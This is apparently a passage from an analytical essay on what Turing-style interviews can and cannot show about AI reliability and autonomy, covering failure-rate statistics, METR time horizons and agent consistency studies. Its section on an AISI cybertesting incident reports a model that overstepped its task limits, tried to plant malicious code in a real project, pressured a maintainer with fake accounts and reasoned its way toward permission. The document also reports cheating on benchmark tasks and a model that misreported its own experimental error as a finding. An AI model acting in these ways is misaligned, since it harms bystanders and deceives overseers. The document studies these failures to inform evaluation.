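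Between May and August 2026, Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, more than any other model that played them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of the rules. It could play nearly all of the games but had trouble working out their rules. A judge who explains a new game clearly therefore makes the test easier.

An ordinary foil may also fail the hard version, in which case the judge would learn little from the machine's failure. At least one person won each game at the first attempt, but many of the players were puzzle enthusiasts, and some spent more than an hour on a single game. A game for a two-hour test should have a rule that most people can find in about ten minutes.

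ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known test of this kind. It replaces the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 with visual games that come without instructions. *VISTA* (2026) explains that the scoring compares players with people seeing the game for the first time. A player who finishes a level in as many actions as this human baseline gets full marks. Taking more actions lowers the score, and an unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels build on what the player learned earlier and count for more.

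*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 12.58% in an early preview, while more than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games and won most of them. Battleday and colleagues report that Prime Agent, a system built on Claude Opus 5, has since scored 95.5% on the public games. This is weaker evidence than a similar score on secret games, because developers can study public games in advance. On the two hardest tiers of Battleday and colleagues' own games, Prime Agent did no better than Opus 5 with minimal software around it.

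Machines have clearly become much better at learning from experience within a single session. They still fail to find the rules of some games that a determined person can solve, but to use one in a test, a judge would have to prepare it carefully and keep it secret.

### Interviews over several days

If a test lasts several days, the judge can ask what the candidate did last night. A human foil can answer from memory, but a machine has to invent an evening that fits the weather, the news and everything it has said about its life, and remember it for the rest of the test.

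Five six-hour days of questioning, at one question a minute, would produce about 108,000 tokens, which would probably still fit in the model's context window. If the software also kept 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each reply, the total would be about 1.9 million, and the developers would have to discard the reasoning or summarise it. Summarising, or compaction, has unpredictable effects. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that after compaction one small model recovered some of the accuracy it had lost in a long conversation, while a larger one continued to get worse. *ContextEcho* found that compaction did not reliably bring a model back to its original manner. The system also has to stop using information that is out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests this by checking whether answers still contain facts that are no longer true.

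People also improve between sessions. A foil who learned a game on Monday may have practised with a flatmate by Tuesday. A machine's parameters normally stay fixed, so it has to improve by reading its earlier games or notes about them. Developers could train it further overnight if the test's rules allow it.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measures this kind of improvement in office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and a system must pass one level to reach the next. The system's parameters stay fixed, but it can keep notes and reusable procedures and apply what it learned at earlier levels. Given one chance to revise failed work after feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

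These figures look worse than they are, because a system that fails one level never reaches the levels after it. A system that passed 76% of the levels it reached, regardless of what it had learned, would clear about 47% of all levels and complete about 25% of the tasks. The best system's results are close to these. It was fairly good at individual assignments, but the totals alone don't show that it got better with experience.

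### An example interrogation

Suppose a judge has two hours with one candidate. At the start, she apologises for typing slowly, because she shut her thumb in a car door that morning. She asks where the candidate grew up and gets it to defend an opinion, such as that schools should require uniforms.

After ten minutes, she teaches it a game. There are 12 pebbles, and the players take turns removing one, two or three. A player may not take the number the other player just took. A player who cannot move loses.

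The candidate begins by taking three pebbles, and the judge takes two, which leaves seven. The candidate takes one, the judge two, the candidate one, and the judge the last three. The candidate's mistake was taking one pebble from seven. Taking three would have left the judge with four, and a player who has to move with four left always loses against good play. The judge then asks whether they should also allow taking four, and decides against it. They play twice more and talk about other things for an hour.

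| An hour later, the judge | A person would probably | Signs of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| asks for something relaxing to do with her hands that evening | think of the thumb and joke about it, or forget it and suggest knitting | suggesting knitting after proving that it remembers everything else, or repeating the remark about the thumb word for word |
| starts another game with 12 pebbles | check one of the rules, then play a little better than before | taking four pebbles, or suddenly playing perfectly |
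| asks what the candidate did wrong in the first game | say roughly that it should have left her with four | listing all six moves, or describing a mistake that it didn't make |
| asks after the candidate's sister, whom it has never mentioned | be puzzled | saying that she is fine, and giving her a name |
| says that all her friends disagree about uniforms, and later that poor families struggle to afford them | shrug at the first point and take the second seriously | giving way to both, or repeating its first answer |

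The pebble game tests for several weaknesses that researchers have found. A candidate that takes four pebbles is treating a rejected suggestion as a rule, as the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment often did. Like the question about the cat, the question about the thumb contains no word that would lead a simple search back to the earlier remark.

A leading model would probably see at once that it should leave a multiple of four pebbles, but playing that well from the first move would make it look unlike a beginner. If it loses on purpose to seem human, it has to explain an hour later how it came to make the mistake. It can do this from the transcript, but the explanation has to fit the rest of its play. For example, it can't credibly say that it only just noticed the importance of four if it was already leaving four pebbles in the second game.

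None of these signs proves much alone. A tired foil may take four pebbles, and a polite one who has a sister may say that she is fine, assuming they mentioned her earlier. The judge needs several such traps and should use the same ones on every candidate.

### When forgetting looks human

Perfect memory can also give a machine away. Suppose the judge asks ten questions about small details from the first hour. A person with a 70% chance of remembering each detail has less than a 3% chance of getting all ten right. A machine with a 98% chance of remembering each detail has an 82% chance, so it is about 29 times as likely as the person to get a perfect score.

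How much a memory test tells the judge depends on whether the human foil can scroll up. Most chat programs let both sides reread the whole conversation, and a foil who does so will also get a perfect score. The judge could then learn more from the delay than from the answer, since a person needs time to find the right message. The rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet don't mention scrolling or taking notes, so the committee would have to decide. Hiding earlier messages from the foils would give the judges a useful clue, while leaving them visible would mostly test whether the foils take the trouble to reread them.

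A developer can prompt a machine to forget details sometimes, as the persona prompt in the Finnish test did. But forgetting three details in ten at random wouldn't look human, because people forget selectively. Most would forget whether the game started with 12 pebbles or 13, but they would remember that the judge hurt her thumb and where they grew up. The machine also has to keep track of what it has pretended to forget, though it can always claim to have just remembered something.

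To prepare a memory test, judges could adapt French's proposal for word associations. They could hold the same conversation with a few dozen volunteers, record what each remembers after an hour, and compare the candidates' recall with the volunteers'. But developers could collect the same data and train a machine to forget the same details.

If a judge and a machine agree that taking four pebbles is not allowed in their game, and the machine takes four an hour later, the judge has found a weakness. The same failure would also matter to someone who had changed their mind about an order and needed the machine to remember the change. Remembering too much can also give a machine away, but it isn't a weakness.

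## One passed interview and reliability across millions of conversations

A judge who tests a machine's memory for two hours can learn a lot about how it handles one conversation. To predict how it would perform at work, people also need to know its reliability, or how rarely it fails across many uses, including rare and hostile ones. Even a long Turing test has too few conversations to measure this.

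### What nine clean interviews rule out

A session of three trials under the Kapor–Kurzweil rules contains nine interviews with the machine. If all nine go perfectly, the machine might never fail, or it might fail fairly often and have been lucky. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on the plausible failure rate at the rate that would produce such a perfect run only 5% of the time.

If the machine fails a share p of interviews, and the interviews are independent, the chance that it passes all nine is (1 − p)⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/9), or about 0.717, so p is about 28%. At 95% confidence, a machine that passes all nine interviews could still fail more than a quarter of the time.

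The same equation gives the number of clean interviews needed to establish a lower rate. For n interviews, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean interviews, or 60,000 hours. One judge interviewing the machine for 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would need 30 years. If the machine failed once, the number needed would rise to about 47,000.

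| Clean two-hour interviews | Hours of questioning | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 28% |
| 30 | 60 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 600 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 60,000 | 0.01% |

Passing all nine interviews would rule out a very unreliable machine, since one that failed half the time would have only a 1 in 512 chance of doing so. But under the bet's rules, a machine can pass a trial even if one of the three judges identifies it. A machine identified by one judge in every trial would have failed three of its nine interviews, and its true failure rate could be as high as two thirds.

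Most conversations with a chatbot are much shorter than two hours, so failures can also be counted per short conversation. At one question a minute, the nine interviews contain 1,080 questions, equivalent to 108 conversations of ten questions each. If the machine handled all 108 well, and they were independent, the highest plausible failure rate would be about 2.7% per conversation, roughly a tenth of the 28% per interview. At that rate, a billion conversations would still include 27 million failures.

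### From one session to a billion conversations

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each had only one conversation a week, they would have a billion conversations in about six days. A failure rate of one in 10,000 conversations would mean 100,000 failures in that time.

Ordinary testing would probably miss a fault that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 conversations. Someone who held 1,000 test conversations would have a 90% chance of never seeing it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and users then send billions a day.

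Multiplying a failure rate by a billion gives the average number of failures in a billion conversations, but it treats each conversation as an independent sample from the same distribution. In practice, copies of a model share their faults, and users ask for different things than judges do.

### Copies share the same faults

Suppose 10,000 tax clerks each have a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new rule, and their mistakes are independent. About 100 will get it wrong, and the number will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. Now suppose 10,000 copies of one model do the same job, and there is a 1% chance that the model has misunderstood the rule. The average number of mistaken copies is still 100, but either all 10,000 are wrong or none are. A customer who doubts one clerk's answer can ask another clerk, but a second copy of the model will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

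Real models fall somewhere between these extremes because they pick tokens partly at random, so two copies can give different answers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50%, but asking another copy would not have helped on the tasks it always failed.

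Shared faults also make a perfect session less informative. If all nine judges ask about childhood, opinions and word puzzles, the ninth interview adds less evidence than the first. The calculation assumes that the interviews are a random sample of the uses that matter, but no panel of judges would ask for tax advice, medical advice and help with a lease in the same proportions as users.

### Attackers, rare requests and forgivable mistakes

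Some users try to make the model fail. If a harmful request gets past a model's safeguards once in 10,000 attempts, someone who automates 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester needs the same number of attempts to show that the rate is lower. Because copies of the model share faults, an attacker who finds wording that works consistently can publish it for others to use. Judges in an adversarial test also attack the machine, but they want it to reveal that it isn't human, while a thief may want a customer's address.

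A request too rare to be likely to come up in an interview can also come from many users. If one user in a million asks about a particular drug interaction in a given week, 1.2 billion users will ask about it 1,200 times. If the judges' 1,080 questions were a random sample of what users ask, there would be about a 0.1% chance that they included it.

A judge will also forgive mistakes that a person might make. The imagined player in Turing's paper gets an addition wrong by 100, which helps it pass as human, but the same mistake on an invoice costs someone money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A judge would probably find the same mistake about employment law believable from a Turing test candidate who claimed to run a café.

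### Half the time and four times in five

METR measures how much a model's performance depends on the required success rate. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times as the task lengths. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it would succeed four times in five. Both refer to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works on it.

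Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
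| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Models are becoming more dependable in absolute terms. The best 80% horizon in the table rose from 49 minutes to about three hours in five months. But METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the ratio between them is not shrinking much. The estimates are also rough, especially for the longest tasks. The margin of error for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

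Anyone planning to use a model without supervision would want to know its 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The existing curve allows a rough estimate. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon, 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon and 99 to 1 at the 99% horizon. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is 5.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 3.3 such steps, because ln 99 is 3.3 times ln 4, so the 99% horizon would be shorter by a factor of 5.6^3.3, or about 300. Since the 50% horizon is 17.4 hours, the 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes.

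That figure is unreliable because it depends on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. The reanalysis found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A small change in how well a model does on short tasks could therefore move its 99% horizon most of the way from 3 minutes to 30.

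Cheating is another problem. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that its 50% horizon would be about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR has no horizons for several newer models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

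### Dependability on real work

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and most jobs have neither. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figures give about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

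These ratios may exaggerate the gap. Naam had to estimate the benchmark horizons from an index of other tests, and critics say some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than one task in five were impossible, no model could reach 80%, however reliable it was on the rest.

An average success rate also hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to report that OpenAI's systems completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A judge who asked only about training runs would greatly overestimate the systems' overall reliability.

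The research organisation Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They consider this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of that work.

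One of the mistakes would be very hard to detect in an interview. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A judge who heard only the finding would have no reason to doubt it, since the mistake was in the settings.

Epoch uses Fable 5.1 to make basic charts because it usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt. That is reliable enough when someone checks the chart before publishing it. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is not fit to work without supervision.

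### Succeeding every time

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Researchers use two measures of their success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, pass@5 is 99.999%, but pass^5 is only 59%. If an agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the rest, both measures average 90% across the tasks. A large gap between the two therefore means that the agent's results vary from one attempt to the next on the same task.

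If a rule accepts a single demonstration, developers can keep entering a machine until it passes. That makes a Turing test closer to pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Users need a measure closer to pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. A long job likewise requires every step to succeed. Metavert notes that a system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time.

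Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do.

All the models had low consistency, with a clear gap between pass@k and pass^k. Over two years, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

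Most models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools time out or return errors. Surprisingly, many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". A judge could test for this weakness by asking the same question in several ways, though a human foil would soon question the repetition.

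Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The study covers only two sets of tasks, and developers have released stronger models since it ended.

Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error. Aviation engineers instead analyse how each part can fail, add backups, and require critical software to behave the same way every time. Nobody yet understands language models well enough to replace testing with that kind of analysis.

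### Forecasting failures before they happen

If waiting for a rare failure takes too long, developers can try to predict it from smaller tests. Jones and colleagues do this by estimating how likely each query is to produce a particular unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A query that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks safe to almost anyone who tries it once, but it still has a small chance of producing the behaviour.

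The more queries users send, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of queries rises tenfold, the logarithm of the worst query's probability of triggering the behaviour shrinks by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 460, the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 15. A tester who tried each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not see the behaviour, but it would probably appear among a million queries from users.

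Jones and colleagues checked the method by using 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. For harmful requests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models in their test of the worst query, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

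The forecasts rely on the ten riskiest queries in the test, so they depend heavily on which queries the test includes. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. A transcript of a Turing test would not be enough to make such a forecast, because it contains only one reply to each question. The organisers could ask the machine the judges' questions thousands of times afterwards to find out whether its good answers were typical, though only for the kinds of questions that judges ask.

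### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots answer voters' questions. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that in October, about 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, adds that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into, for example, missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

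The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

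Such mistakes would hardly matter in a Turing test. Most human foils don't know the registration deadline in Michigan's 4th district, so a wrong guess would seem natural, and a judge would have to look up the answer to notice it. But the same mistake could mislead a voter, and if a chatbot makes it consistently, every voter in the district who asks will get the same wrong date. At a rate of 5.9%, a million questions about voting would produce 59,000 potentially misleading answers.

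CyberScoop reports that in another study's follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026, the error rates of the two models tested fell to zero. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primary elections for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website. A list with a name missing may contain no false statement, so the error rate depends on what the testers count as an error. By the earlier calculation, zero errors in 300 answers would still be compatible with an error rate of 1%.

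### People get jobs after short interviews too

Employers hire people after an hour or two of conversation, without first requiring 30,000 clean interviews. Expecting more of a machine is fair because employers already know a lot about people, so they can infer much more from an interview with a person.

An applicant who can explain bookkeeping almost certainly also knows that one client's money can't pay another client's bills, and that an angry phone call needs an answer. The interviewer doesn't have to ask, because the applicant learned these things by growing up and going to school among other people. Employers also know roughly, from earlier hires, how interviews relate to later work. A machine's abilities don't come in the same combinations. Current models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet chatbots still get registration deadlines wrong, a combination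 no human applicant has.

Different people also mostly make different mistakes. A firm that hires 1,000 accountants after mediocre interviews will get some bad ones, but the others won't share their particular faults and may catch their errors. If the firm uses one model for all 1,000 jobs instead, any fault the interview missed will be present in every job.

Accountants can share faults too, since those who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its mistake. A developer can correct a shared fault in every copy of a model at once, whereas retraining 1,000 accountants takes months. But an update can also introduce a new fault in every copy.

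Employers don't rely on interviews alone, either. They ask for references and often hire people on probation. The nearest equivalent for a machine is its record in use. At a billion conversations a week, that record grows by 30,000 conversations about every 18 seconds. But somebody has to notice the failures and report them. A voter who received the wrong deadline may discover the mistake only at the polling station and never tell the developer. By then the developer may have replaced the model with a new one, which has no record of its own.

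## What questioning cannot show about acting alone

Nobody has time to supervise much of the work people want from a capable machine. Unsupervised work requires autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over time without a person prompting each step. In a Turing test, the machine replies to each prompt from the judge and then waits for the next one.

### What the judge does for the machine

Suppose a judge wants to know whether a candidate could organise a conference. She asks what it would do if the caterer cancelled two weeks before the event, and it suggests three other firms and drafts a polite email. The answer is good, but she has already told the candidate that something went wrong and what it was. At a real conference, the caterer may just never confirm, and the organiser has to notice, in an inbox of two hundred emails, that the confirmation hasn't arrived.

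The organiser also has to decide that the catering needs attention today and the name badges don't, and then risk a $4,000 deposit on a firm nobody has used before. In the interview, the candidate can list several options and their advantages, and it loses nothing if its favourite would have been a disaster.

Noticing mistakes matters more as the work gets longer. Suppose a job has 100 steps, a machine gets each step right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. A machine that never notices its mistakes will complete the job only 13% of the time, while one that finds and repairs nine mistakes in ten will succeed 82% of the time. In an interview, both would give good answers to 98% of the questions. If the judge responds to a bad answer by asking "Are you sure?", she alerts the machine to a mistake it would have to notice by itself when working alone.

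Tanmay Gupta, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026) that many weaknesses of current models don't show up in tasks that need only a single output, because most valuable work is a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. An interview has many steps, but the machine's replies can change only what the judge asks next.

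### Right answers and wrong conduct

A machine may also know the right thing to do and not do it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left the real internet connected and turned off some of the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its public models.

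Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems; nobody discovered the model's actions by questioning it.

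In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report AISI released in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared what Mythos 5 did with what it said when questioned. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with the outside world simulated so that nobody could be harmed, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

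With about four added facts, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked as often as before. Even with 16 added facts, it attacked in every replay they observed. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A judge who had only asked questions would probably have found its answers reassuring.

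Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that training may have shaped the model's answers to direct questions more than its conduct in long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training details needed to check this. They also found that the model tended to reason towards conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Every clearly invalid argument they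 recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

Anyone who forecasts when machines will be able to do a security tester's job unsupervised has to count knowing when to stop as part of the ability, because a company would dismiss a tester who attacked bystanders. A forecaster who left that out could still say that Mythos 5 showed plenty of capability, since the model found an indirect route to its goal and took several steps along it without help. An interview would not have revealed this either.

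### Tests that replace conversation with work

Several researchers have proposed tests that keep Turing's free and suspicious judge but have the machine carry out a task. Andrew Ng describes one in a January 2026 letter in the same issue of The Batch. In his "Turing-AGI Test", the candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, works at a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs a job lasting several days and does not reveal it in advance. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

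Ng keeps the judge because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. In his test, the machine doesn't have to hide what it is, so it needs no persona and can work faster than a person. It also has to learn from correction over several days, which a two-hour interview can barely test.

The call-centre example is a weak test of autonomy, however, because each caller tells the operator what to do next. A judge could set a harder job with the same equipment, such as persuading more customers to renew contracts that end in March, and let the candidate decide whom to call and what to offer. Ng also doesn't say how many jobs a machine must do. A machine that could do 60% of all remote jobs would have a 60% chance of passing a test with one randomly chosen job, but less than a 1% chance of passing ten in a row.

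In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg proposes a two-stage test for minimal AGI, which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. The machine first attempts a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know how well people usually do. If it falls short on any of them, it fails. If it passes them all, a team spends "a month or two" looking for another ordinary cognitive task that it can't do, and may examine its inner workings to find one. The machine fails if the team finds a single example.

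Legg explained the reason for searching for gaps in an earlier interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. No collection of tasks can cover everything people do, so a machine might pass a fixed collection and still be unable to do something people can. If people who try hard cannot find such a gap, Legg is willing to ignore it for practical purposes.

Taken literally, Legg's rule would be too strict for people as well. If a machine failed one ordinary task in 1,000 by chance, a team that tried 10,000 tasks would expect ten failures. The rule makes sense only if the team has to find a kind of task that the machine fails consistently. In the podcast, Legg mentioned learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job, and judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away.

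Current systems would presumably fail this test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that in September 2026 Legg thought it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived. The institute, which Legg helps direct, wrote in its launch essay that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, though it expects those gaps to close soon.

Rahimov and colleagues propose adding real online tasks to the guessing game, though they did not try this in their own experiment. The judge would still have to say which party is human, so a machine that can build a website in four minutes would have to wait an afternoon before delivering it to seem human. They also suggest letting both parties use the internet and other AI systems. The human participant could then have a language model build the website, and the judge would be comparing the work of two machines.

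The costs in the table are based on an assumed rate of $300 an hour for everyone involved. The assumed time for Ng's test is one eight-hour day for the judge to design the job, three days for the judge to supervise it, and three days for the professional to do it. For Legg's search, it is two months for a team of ten. For Rahimov and colleagues' version, it is a two-hour session with one judge and one foil.

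| Proposal | What the testers see | Rough cost | The machine passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | how a candidate learns and does one job over several days | $16,800 per job | it works as well as a skilled human |
| Legg | any cognitive task the team can think of, and the machine's inner workings | $960,000, plus the collection of tasks | nobody finds an ordinary task it can't do |
| Rahimov and colleagues | conversation and finished products | $1,200 per session, plus purchases | judges can't tell it from a human |

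A machine could easily pass Ng's test and fail Legg's, or the reverse. One that outperformed experienced call-centre staff for three days would pass Ng's test, but it would fail Legg's if it could not compare the two cars. A machine without any such gap might pass Legg's test and still be a worse accountant than a professional. Legg's search covers far more kinds of task than Ng's test, but a team with two months cannot watch the machine run a six-month project.

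### How long agents work without help

The most direct measure of autonomy would be how long an agent works before someone has to step in. Most published figures measure something else. METR's time horizons, for example, refer to human working time, and the rewrite of Bun had a supervisor. OpenAI's internal figures come closer, because they count research tasks that its systems completed without human help. In the AISI incident, an agent kept going for so long that the software had to summarise the earlier part of the work for the model.

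Other evidence comes from benchmarks in which a model operates software or completes a piece of work. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* collected the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A model can therefore answer nearly all of a set of extremely hard questions correctly and still fail many practical tasks. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, these percentages can't show that the model is better at mathematics than at office work.

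An agent's performance also depends on the software around it. On the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. To infer anything about autonomy from an interview, organisers would therefore have to say which software the machine used, and employers would have to use the same software.

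Nobody seems to have tested directly whether skill in conversation predicts how well a machine works alone. For GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models' results in the imitation game, so even a model with many agent scores has no Turing test result to compare them with. One comparison suggests that the connection is weak. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 did little better than Llama 3.1, although it is a year newer and far better at long programming tasks. But lay interrogators who mostly make small talk would hardly notice a difference in programming skill, and two hours of questioning by experts might distinguish the two models.

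Skill at answering interrogators and skill at working alone are probably somewhat related, because both depend on following instructions and remembering what has happened, and developers tend to improve them together. To measure the connection, researchers could give a dozen models the same persona prompt, have experts question each for two hours, and then give each the same week of unaided work. With only twelve models, the correlation between the two sets of scores would have to exceed about 0.58 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

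### Simulating a project in text

Defenders of the interview can reply that a judge could simulate organizing a conference instead of asking the candidate questions about it. She gives the candidate a budget of $30,000 and an inbox of 15 messages, in which the main speaker's flight lands a day after the talk and there is nothing from the caterer. She asks only what the candidate does each morning, and tells it what happens as a result. If each simulated day takes six minutes, a two-hour test covers 20 working days. The judge can see whether the candidate notices that the caterer hasn't confirmed, and whether it spends the first week on name badges.

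This is a strong reply, because a language model that works through a command line also types text and reads text back, whether the response comes from a real computer or from someone imitating one. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on this in their replays, where software wrote the responses that the internet would have sent. The staged episodes revealed conduct that direct questions had missed. By staging a situation, a judge can therefore learn things that only asking about it could not reveal.

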